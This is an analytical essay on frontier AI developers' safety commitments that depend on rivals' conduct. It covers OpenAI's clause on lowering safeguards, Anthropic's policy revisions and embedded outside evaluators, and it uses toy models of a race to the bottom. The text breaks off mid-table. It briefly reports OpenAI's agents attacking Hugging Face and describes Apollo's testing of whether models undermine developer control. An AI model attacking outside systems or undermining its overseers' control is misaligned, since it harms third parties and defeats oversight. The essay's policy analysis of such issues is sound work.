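Several frontier developers have set out what they may do if a rival is less careful than they are. These commitments are reciprocal, meaning that they depend on what rivals do. A downward clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival's are lower, while an upward clause requires it to raise them if rivals' are higher. Each clause also has an anchor, which is the level among rivals' standards that the developer ties its own to, such as the lowest (the floor), the median or the highest.

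Most downward clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models already pose. If criminals can already get help with hacking from a rival's unguarded model, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause on lowering safeguards in response to rivals. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires such safeguards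 for a Critical model even during development.

The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
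- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company lists the confirmation as a condition too, which makes four.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards under this clause but doesn't have to. A rival's poor safeguards against hacking would not let OpenAI relax its safeguards against biological weapons. A developer that lags behind can't trigger the clause until its model reaches the High threshold, however careless it is. After that, one careless developer is enough to trigger it, even if all the others are strict. The reference point is therefore the least careful developer's safeguards, although OpenAI's must stay stronger than those.

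Whether OpenAI can meet the first condition depends on how risks combine. In the earlier example, 100 attackers are spread over five models, four of which stop 95% of attackers while the fifth stops 50%. Suppose one of the four careful developers weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60%, which is still more protective than the fifth. If attackers never switch models, successful attacks rise from 14 to 21. If everyone stopped on the first four models moves to the fifth, successful attacks rise only from 52 to about 56, because half of the attackers who newly succeed on the weakened model would otherwise have succeeded on the fifth. The clause is easiest to justify for misuse by attackers who switch models, and much harder to justify for accidents, where each developer adds its own risk. OpenAI does not define how large an increase would be meaningful.

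The last condition is hard to apply because safeguards have no common scale. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes training a model to refuse, monitoring its users and limiting who gets access. A rival might do better on one of these and worse on another.

OpenAI may also know too little about its rivals to confirm anything rigorously. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make its recent decision to pause training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. So OpenAI could probably confirm that an open release was careless well before it could confirm that a closed rival had poor security.

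OpenAI doesn't name a special decision-maker for the clause, so its usual procedure presumably applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree that a rival's safeguards are worse.

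### Rivals in the ordinary review

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke this clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate this, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight the baseline received or to stay more protective than the rival. A rival's careless release could therefore make a given set of safeguards look sufficient, although the group must still find that they sufficiently minimize the risk.

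The thresholds are harder for rivals to move. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a model that crosses the threshold does not drop back below it when a competitor releases something similar. The level of protection that OpenAI then requires can still change.

OpenAI may not keep its clause on rivals. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite already under way. In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework but does not mention the clause. Two weeks later, when OpenAI classed its Astra model as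 Critical for hacking, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. No replacement seems to have appeared since, so the clause is probably still in force.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its test for accepting a risk is whether the risk remaining after safeguards is within acceptable levels, and the test makes no allowance for a careless rival. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would presumably still have to pass this test for the models that both documents cover.

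### How Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included an exception for extreme emergencies. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that it would imminently cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have justified the exception.

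In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the exception with a much broader footnote. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's model would then add only a little to the danger. The earlier exception had required the other party to be a bad actor and a catastrophe to be imminent.

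Under the footnote, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Both the footnote and OpenAI's clause six months later tied the company's safeguards to those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's clause required it to stay more protective than that rival, while the footnote allowed Anthropic to drop to the rival's level.

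Version 3, from February 2026, is a complete rewrite. In it Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This differs slightly from a strict weakest-link rule, under which a careful company's pause would not affect safety because the lowest standard would stay the same. Anthropic worries that the pause could make things worse by giving a less careful developer the lead. In Gan's model, by contrast, one company's restraint still lowers the risk somewhat.

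The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, so it can include stricter measures without binding Anthropic to adopt them alone. The company also dropped its earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Appendix A sets out what Anthropic would still do in three scenarios.

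In the first case, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe, so that it can deal with the risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has such a lead. The lead depends on how capable rivals' models are, so the commitment would lapse even if the rival that caught up were very careful.

In the second, all competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic commits to strong measures too. This clause can raise Anthropic's safeguards, but whether it applies depends on the least careful competitor, because one without strong measures is enough to stop it from applying. If Anthropic has five relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all five do is only about one in three. Anthropic would also have to know that they did, which is no easier for it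 than for OpenAI.

In the third scenario, which Anthropic calls general upleveling, the company aims to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts whether or not it leads. This is the only scenario of the three in which better safeguards at some rivals could oblige Anthropic to improve while other rivals stay careless. It is also the vaguest, because it doesn't specify which competitors count or what Anthropic should do when their efforts differ.

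Anthropic has revised version 3 several times. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The trust can now ask for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic mentions no change to Appendix A in its notes on these three revisions.

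### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good. It argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if other developers of equally capable models don't adopt them. Google DeepMind recommends these safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

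This downward clause has very few conditions. Google DeepMind does not have to confirm that a particular rival has failed, announce its decision or stay ahead of anyone. The reasoning is stronger for some safeguards than for others. If thieves want any model above a certain capability, one company's strong security only sends them to a worse-defended rival, as in the earlier example. The argument is weaker for a company's monitoring of its own agents, which reduces that company's accidents whatever its rivals do.

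Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has a similar effect without a separate clause on rivals. Meta places a model in its highest risk category, and stops developing it, if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on its list. But a model does not uniquely enable an attack that attackers can already carry out with something else, including a rival's model. A careless release by another company could therefore take Meta's next model out of the highest category. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

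The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, treats existing models more strictly. A company that has signed the code can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.

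Because of that last requirement, a company will usually use one of its own earlier models, since it rarely knows enough about a competitor's closed model. A rival's reckless new release would not qualify. The code therefore allows a company to test less when it has reason to expect an acceptable result, but it does not treat a risk as acceptable merely because a competitor is already taking it.

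### Matching Anthropic's outside evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. In the terms above, this is an upward commitment anchored to the leader, since OpenAI promised to match the company that had gone furthest. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent outside auditors or evaluators.

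Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but can't veto METR's findings.

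Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group.

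OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

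Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

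Critics think this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, a former safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

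Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI may well have met its obligations under the White House accord. But he does not think it has met Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. That seems right on the terms known so far. OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's standard within about two months, without any law requiring it to, but did not reach that standard. The pledge also did not define a match in a way that anyone could hold OpenAI to.

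The evaluators could also make other reciprocal commitments easier to apply. METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to tell whose safeguards are stronger, although confidentiality could prevent it from publishing the comparison. Today, each company must judge its rivals' safeguards mostly from what they choose to disclose.

### Has anyone used a downward clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its main clause, because the company has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. It is much weaker evidence about Google DeepMind's clause, Meta's threshold or OpenAI's ordinary reviews, where a rival's conduct could influence a decision without any announcement.

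OpenAI may already have had a chance to use the clause, which would allow it to consider an adjustment if it judged that Kimi K3, the poorly safeguarded open model, had reached High capability in hacking. Instead, OpenAI tightened its controls that summer. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, an overhead that a less careful rival avoids. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training on its new advanced models by six weeks and did not attribute the delay to safety incidents, either its own or anyone else's.

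Even without a clause that lets it lower its standard in response to rivals, a developer can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. That change applied to every future case and did not require Anthropic to show that a particular rival had released something dangerous.

The table sorts the commitments by direction and anchor. None uses the median.

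| Commitment | Direction | Rivals' conduct that matters | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's emergency exception, 2023 | Downward | A reckless actor is about to cause a catastrophe | Floor |
| Anthropic's footnote, 2024 | Downward | A developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Floor |
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, 2025 | Downward | A developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Just above the floor |
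| OpenAI's ordinary safeguard review, 2025 | Can be downward | Others deploy models past the same threshold | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind's condition on adoption, 2025 | Downward | Others do not adopt similar safeguards | Floor, in effect |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" test, 2025 | Downward | An available model already makes the attack possible | Floor, in effect |
| EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule, 2025 | Downward, for testing only | None, unless a rival's model qualifies as the reference | A model with acceptable risk |
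| Anthropic in the lead, 2026 | Upward, but lapses if the lead goes | Rivals are well behind in capability | None |
| All competitors with strong measures, 2026 | Upward | Every competitor has strong measures | Floor |
| Anthropic's general upleveling, 2026 | Upward | Competitors have better safeguards | None fixed |
| OpenAI's pledge on evaluators, 2026 | Upward | Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | Leader |

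## Do commitments pegged to rivals lock in the lowest standard?

Most downward clauses point to the least careful rival. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate what would happen if every developer had such a clause and used it in full.

Six developers would by themselves choose standards of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2. In each round, every developer looks at its rivals and lets itself fall to the lowest standard among them plus a margin *d*. If *a*ᵢ is the standard that developer *i* would choose by itself, its next standard is:

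*s*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ, lowest rival's standard + *d*)

With *d* = 0, a developer may drop to its least careful rival's level, as Anthropic's 2024 footnote allowed. The sixth developer is at 2, so the other five drop to 2 after one round. With *d* = 1, which resembles OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival, the first five settle at 3 and the sixth stays at 2. The table adds two wider margins and gives the shared level under three aggregation rules.

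| Margin *d* | Where the six settle | Average | Weaker-link (ρ = −1) | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 7 or more | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the fall doesn't lower the shared level, which was already 2. This is the best case for a downward clause. Under the other two rules, the loss is large unless the margin is wide, and OpenAI's clause doesn't specify how wide its margin should be.

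The fall stops at 2, the standard that the least careful developer chose for its own reasons. A race to the bottom would require that developer to keep lowering its standard too. Suppose *d* = 1 and the sixth developer wants to stay two units below everyone else because laxity wins it customers. When the others fall to 3, it drops to 1. They then follow to 2, and it drops to zero.

### If the least careful developer leaves

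If the sixth developer then closes down and *d* = 1, the other five climb to 4, then to 5, and settle at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. With *d* = 0, they stay at 2. All five would choose at least 5 on their own, but each stays at 2 because its four rivals are at 2. Any common level from 0 to 5 would be stable in the same way, much as any common effort is in the minimum-effort game.

This is full lock-in, since the low standard remains after the sixth developer, which caused it, has left. A clause with no margin therefore does harm even under the weakest-link rule, because if the other five had never relaxed, the shared level would have risen from 2 to 5 when the sixth left.

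A developer that has released its weights doesn't really leave by closing, because people can go on using its model.

### What the fall depends on

This happens only if developers use their right to lower their standards, and none has announced doing so. If only the first two developers in the model used it, with *d* = 1, the standards would be 3, 3, 7, 6, 5 and 2.

Developers also have to see one another's standards. A developer that requires firm evidence before lowering its standard, as OpenAI does in its clause, will keep it high when it can't get that evidence, while one that relies on rumour may lower it too far. Suppose *d* = 1 but every developer believes its rivals are two units laxer than they are. Starting from 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, all six reach zero in two rounds, because the error is larger than the margin.

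Finally, a developer must have no independent reason to stay higher. Customers, employees, courts, laws or its own unconditional promises may give it one. Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic still commits to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. They call such commitments relatively modest, but if the first developer in the model promised never to go below 6, it would stop at 6 however low the others went.

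### Small steps from a rising baseline

Standards can also fall without any company copying a rival. When companies judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, each company's release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's model.

Suppose AI carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and six developers take turns releasing models. Each will release a model if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Each step is small, but if every release adds the full tenth, the risk is close to 10% by the time each developer has released four models. The first row of the table shows this rule, and the others show stricter ones.

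| What a developer allows itself to add | After 6 releases | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the current total, per release | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.8% |
| A tenth of the original 1%, per release | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| A tenth of the original 1%, for all its releases together | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A tenth of the original 1%, shared among all six developers | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

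Fixing the baseline, as OpenAI does for its biological threshold, slows the growth, and capping each developer's total stops it. A limit on single releases is also easy to evade. A model that would add 20% fails the test, but two successive models that each add 9.5% both pass and together add about as much.

Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a report of his concern in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

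Small relaxations add up even where the marginal argument is strongest, in misuse by attackers who switch models. In the earlier example, 52 of 100 attackers succeed, mostly through a fifth model that stops only half of them. If one of the four careful developers relaxes from stopping 95% to stopping 60%, between three and four more succeed. If each of the four treats an increase of under five as too small to matter, all four can relax, and 66 attackers succeed. Relaxing does more harm if the fifth developer later starts stopping 95%, because at least 35 attackers then succeed, compared with about nine if the other four had stayed at 95%.

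For accidents, the argument justifies almost no loosening of a developer's safeguards. If its rivals' combined yearly risk is *P* and its own independent risk is *p*, the developer adds *p*(1 − *P*) to the total, which is nearly all of its own risk unless a disaster is already likely. A test based on added risk therefore becomes more lenient as rivals become more dangerous. At *P* = 50%, a developer with a risk of 0.8% adds only 0.4 percentage points.

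### The critics of the two companies

OpenAI's clause drew objections as soon as the company published it in April 2025. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it signaled a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure drives the company's decisions more than safety does. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said such a race was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies changing their standards as their systems come closer to posing a danger, although she was discussing the whole framework, which had also stopped covering political persuasion. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing clearer risk categories when no law required it to.

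The six-developer model supports a narrower complaint than Marcus's. The clause ties a careful company's standard to that of the least careful one, with a margin the careful company sets for itself, but it would not by itself send standards to zero.

Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer contains a clause of that kind, so its critics raise a different objection. Mowshowitz argues that under the new policy, unlike the old footnote, Anthropic is willing to cross a danger threshold first, even if the added risk is not small. This objection is serious for a company at the frontier, because the first developer to reach a dangerous capability has no equally capable rival with weaker safeguards, whose model could make the risk added by its own marginal.

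Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all its competitors are transparently doing the right thing, "we are committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz reads this as a commitment to be as responsible as the least responsible major rival, and replies that "reality does not grade on a curve". He expects Anthropic to do much better than that, but by choice rather than because the commitment requires it.

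### Giving the lead to a careless rival

Anthropic's main defence is that a company which holds back alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Whether holding back makes the world more dangerous depends on how the risks combine. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to lead, and only the leader's system is dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 5% when the careful developer leads and 20% when the careless one does, the overall chance is 12.5%. If the careful developer then slows down, the chance of disaster under its lead falls to 1%, but its chance of leading falls to 20%, and the overall chance rises to 16.2%.

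If both systems are dangerous whoever leads, the same restraint lowers the chance of disaster from 24% to 20.8%. Even when only the leader matters, restraint lowers the risk as long as the careful developer keeps at least about a 40% chance of leading. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger against a long pause than a short one. The best open-weight models trail by several months, so a delay of a few weeks, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, probably does little to help them catch up. It may do more to help a closed rival that is almost as advanced.

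Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model's terms, the sixth developer is at 2 because it prefers to be, and the others can't get it to go higher by setting an example.

Karnofsky also argues that a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone at such a time would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it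 easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine favouring a unilateral pause in some circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

He says the old pledge also put great pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because finding that it had could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls as a result.

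Karnofsky is almost as wary of strict promises tied to competitors. A company that vows to pause until it has proof of its rivals' safeguards could be committing to something costly that nobody thinks is useful. He regards Anthropic's commitments about competitors mainly as a signal of its intentions. They still have their own appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

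Many critics agree that the old pledge was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but should be held accountable for breaking a promise. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and considers the new policy an improvement, concedes that he and others made the old commitments sound firmer than they should have.

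A more damaging reply is that Karnofsky takes the political climate as given, when Anthropic helps to shape it. Mowshowitz complains that the company's leaders have rarely said in public, and with enough urgency, that competition is forcing them to drop precautions they believe in. Williams and Freund, who are friendlier to the new policy, also conclude from its reasoning that if acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pressing harder for rules that bind all companies.

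### Promises that a company will not keep

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They describe three options for Anthropic if it found itself without adequate safeguards. It could have kept its pledge, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge but invoked the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and offered something else, as it did. Williams and Freund prefer the last option to a promise the company would not have honoured, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

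Anthropic instead offered a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Both depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund's main fear is that some may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Standards could then fall together even if no company had a clause about rivals.

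They are probably right that an honest conditional promise is better than an empty absolute one. But Anthropic had more choices than those three, and Williams and Freund name some of the others. The company could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Promises like these are easy enough to keep whatever rivals do.

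### Starting high or starting low

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic does when it knows nothing about its rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started from a high level of protection and let the company lower it if competitors were lax. The new policy starts from a lower level, and the company raises it if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead.

If we leave the lead aside, the two policies would give the same result for a company that knew its rivals' conduct perfectly. Suppose instead that it can establish their conduct with probability *q*, and that they are strict with probability *p*. A company that starts high ends up high unless it has evidence of laxity:

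1 − *q*(1 − *p*)

A company that starts low ends up high only with evidence of strictness:

*qp*

The probability that the company ends up at the high standard differs by 1 − *q* between the two policies, whatever the value of *p*. This is because the default decides the outcome only when the company can't find out whether its rivals are strict or lax. If it can find out 30% of the time and rivals are as likely to be strict as lax, it ends up at the high standard 85% of the time under the first policy and 15% under the second.

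The effect is stronger when every developer follows the same rule. Six developers that all start with high standards, and lower them only when they see a lax rival, can keep them high indefinitely. If all six start with low standards and each waits for the others to raise theirs, none of them does, even if all would be glad to.

A high starting point does much less good if the company won't stick to it. If it honoured the first policy one time in five and otherwise used the low standard, the 85% would fall to 17%, hardly better than starting low. Outsiders who had relied on the promise would also have been misled. How much harm Anthropic did by changing its default depends on how likely it was to keep the old pledge, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company gives some reason to doubt that it would have.

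### "I will if you will"

A conditional promise can also raise effort. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Global Carbon Pricing* with a game in which ten selfish players have $10 each. Each player pledges part of it to a common pot, which a referee doubles and divides equally. Players get back only 20 cents for each dollar they pay in, so if everyone pays exactly what they pledged, the selfish choice is to pledge nothing.

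The referee then changes one rule so that everyone pays only the lowest amount pledged. A player can now pledge $10 without risk, because if somebody else pledges $3, he pays only $3 too. If his own pledge is the lowest, raising it by a dollar costs him a dollar and brings him two, because the other nine also pay a dollar more. Selfish players should all pledge $10 and each finish with $20.

The treaty that Caparrós and colleagues tested in the minimum-effort game protected its members with the same lowest-proposal rule.

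Cramton and colleagues argued against the Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target and the parties review progress later. They expected the reviews to lower targets rather than raise them, as the agreement's supporters hoped, because people in repeated laboratory games of this kind usually give something at first, then less as they see others holding back. Safety frameworks that each company writes for itself and revises after looking at its rivals are open to the same objection.

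Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea in Munich. Groups of four could invest in a project whose benefits depended on the sum of their investments. In the main experiment, members differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project. They first chose whether to negotiate, and those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals. In some groups, each negotiator then committed to an amount of their own. In others, the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them. In the rest, the lowest proposal became the minimum investment for all negotiators. Those who didn't negotiate could invest whatever they liked.

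The table gives average investment as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| What the negotiators settled | Agreement enforced | Agreement not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own figure | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each, agreed by all | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum, set by the lowest proposal | 83% | 52% |

People were about as willing to join the talks under the lowest-proposal rule (82%) as when they named their own figures (83%). When all four took part and the agreement was binding, they committed to 96% of the best amount. Only 43% of negotiations over separate figures ended in agreement, apparently because the four had no obvious way to divide the burden. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players alike, agreeing on separate figures worked about as well as the lowest-proposal rule (58% and 57%), while individual commitments still did worse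 (41%).

That last result is a warning for AI because safeguards, unlike carbon prices, have no common scale. Developers would probably need a common, measurable requirement, such as the share of attacks a model must withstand in a shared test, before anyone could say whose proposal was lowest.

Commitments pegged to rivals would also need enforcement. If nine players in the $10 game pay in full and the tenth secretly pays nothing, the tenth finishes with $28 and the others with $18. Anyone who expects cheating has less reason to pay, and a high pledge is no longer safe. In the Munich experiment, enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under the lowest-proposal rule, compared with 11 and 14 under the other two rules. Even without enforcement, the lowest-proposal rule did slightly better than the other rules did with it, so promises still had some effect. But the participants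 were strangers in a laboratory, and a developer that breaks its word may gain far more than they could.

Schmidt and Ockenfels also acknowledge that there will always be some countries that want a very low commitment, and that a rule applying the lowest proposal to everyone would let them block the rest. They suggest starting with a club of willing countries and drawing in the others later with rewards and penalties.

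The sixth developer in the model could cause the same trouble by joining an agreement and proposing 2, the level it chooses when acting alone, but it might propose more if its rivals had to match it. In the Munich game, a purely selfish player acting alone would invest nothing, yet negotiators under the binding lowest-proposal rule committed to 89% of the best amount on average. A developer that cuts corners for fear of falling behind could respond the same way. If the sixth developer would still want 2 with everyone else held to the same level, the other five would do better to make their agreement without it, though they would still be exposed to the risks from its models.

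## Should a commitment be pegged to the floor, the median or the leader?

Six developers started with care levels of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2. When each could drop to the level of its least careful rival, all of them ended at 2. Pegging the commitment to a higher level would have prevented most of that drop.

Suppose each developer may drop no lower than the median of its five rivals. The developer at 9 has rivals at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2, so it falls to 6. Those at 8 and 7 also fall to 6, and the other three don't move. The final levels are 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 2. If each developer may instead drop no lower than its highest rival, the one at 9 falls to 8 and nobody else moves, which leaves 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2.

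The average standard falls from 6.2 to 5.2 under the median anchor and to 6.0 under the leader anchor. With the weaker-link formula at ρ = −1, the shared level falls from 4.8 to 4.4 under the median anchor and barely changes under the leader anchor. Under the strict weakest-link rule, it stays at 2 with either anchor. The choice of anchor therefore matters for accidents but hardly at all for misuse by attackers who switch models.

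The anchor also determines how many careless developers it takes to bring down the rest. It takes one if commitments are pegged to the floor, three if they are pegged to the median, and five if they are pegged to the leader. With the median, the careful developers stay at 6 when two others are at 2. If a third is also at 2, most of each careful developer's rivals are careless, and the careful developers fall to 2 as well.

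No anchor helps if all six start at 2, because each one's lowest, median and highest rivals are then at 2 as well.

All of these are downward clauses, so the sixth developer remains at 2. An upward clause would change that:

| Each developer must rise to | Where the six settle | Extra effort in total |
|---|---|---|
| Its lowest rival | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 | 3 |
| The median of its rivals | 9, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8 |
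| Its highest rival | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 17 |

Even the lowest anchor raises the sixth developer from 2 to 5. But a developer that prefers 2 has no reason to sign the clause, so something else has to compel it.

### Games that the median decides

The economists who ran the 1990 minimum-effort experiment also tried a game in which the group's median effort mattered. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, wanted to know whether players would be guided by the best equilibrium, the safest choice or their own history. Crawford describes the design. Groups of nine each chose an effort *e* from 1 to 7, learned the median *M*, and played again. In the main version each player earned:

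π = $0.10 × *M* − $0.05 × (*M* − *e*)² + $0.60

Everyone gains from a higher median, and everyone loses by being far from it in either direction. The table gives some of the payoffs.

| Own effort | Median is 7 | Median is 5 | Median is 3 | Median is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
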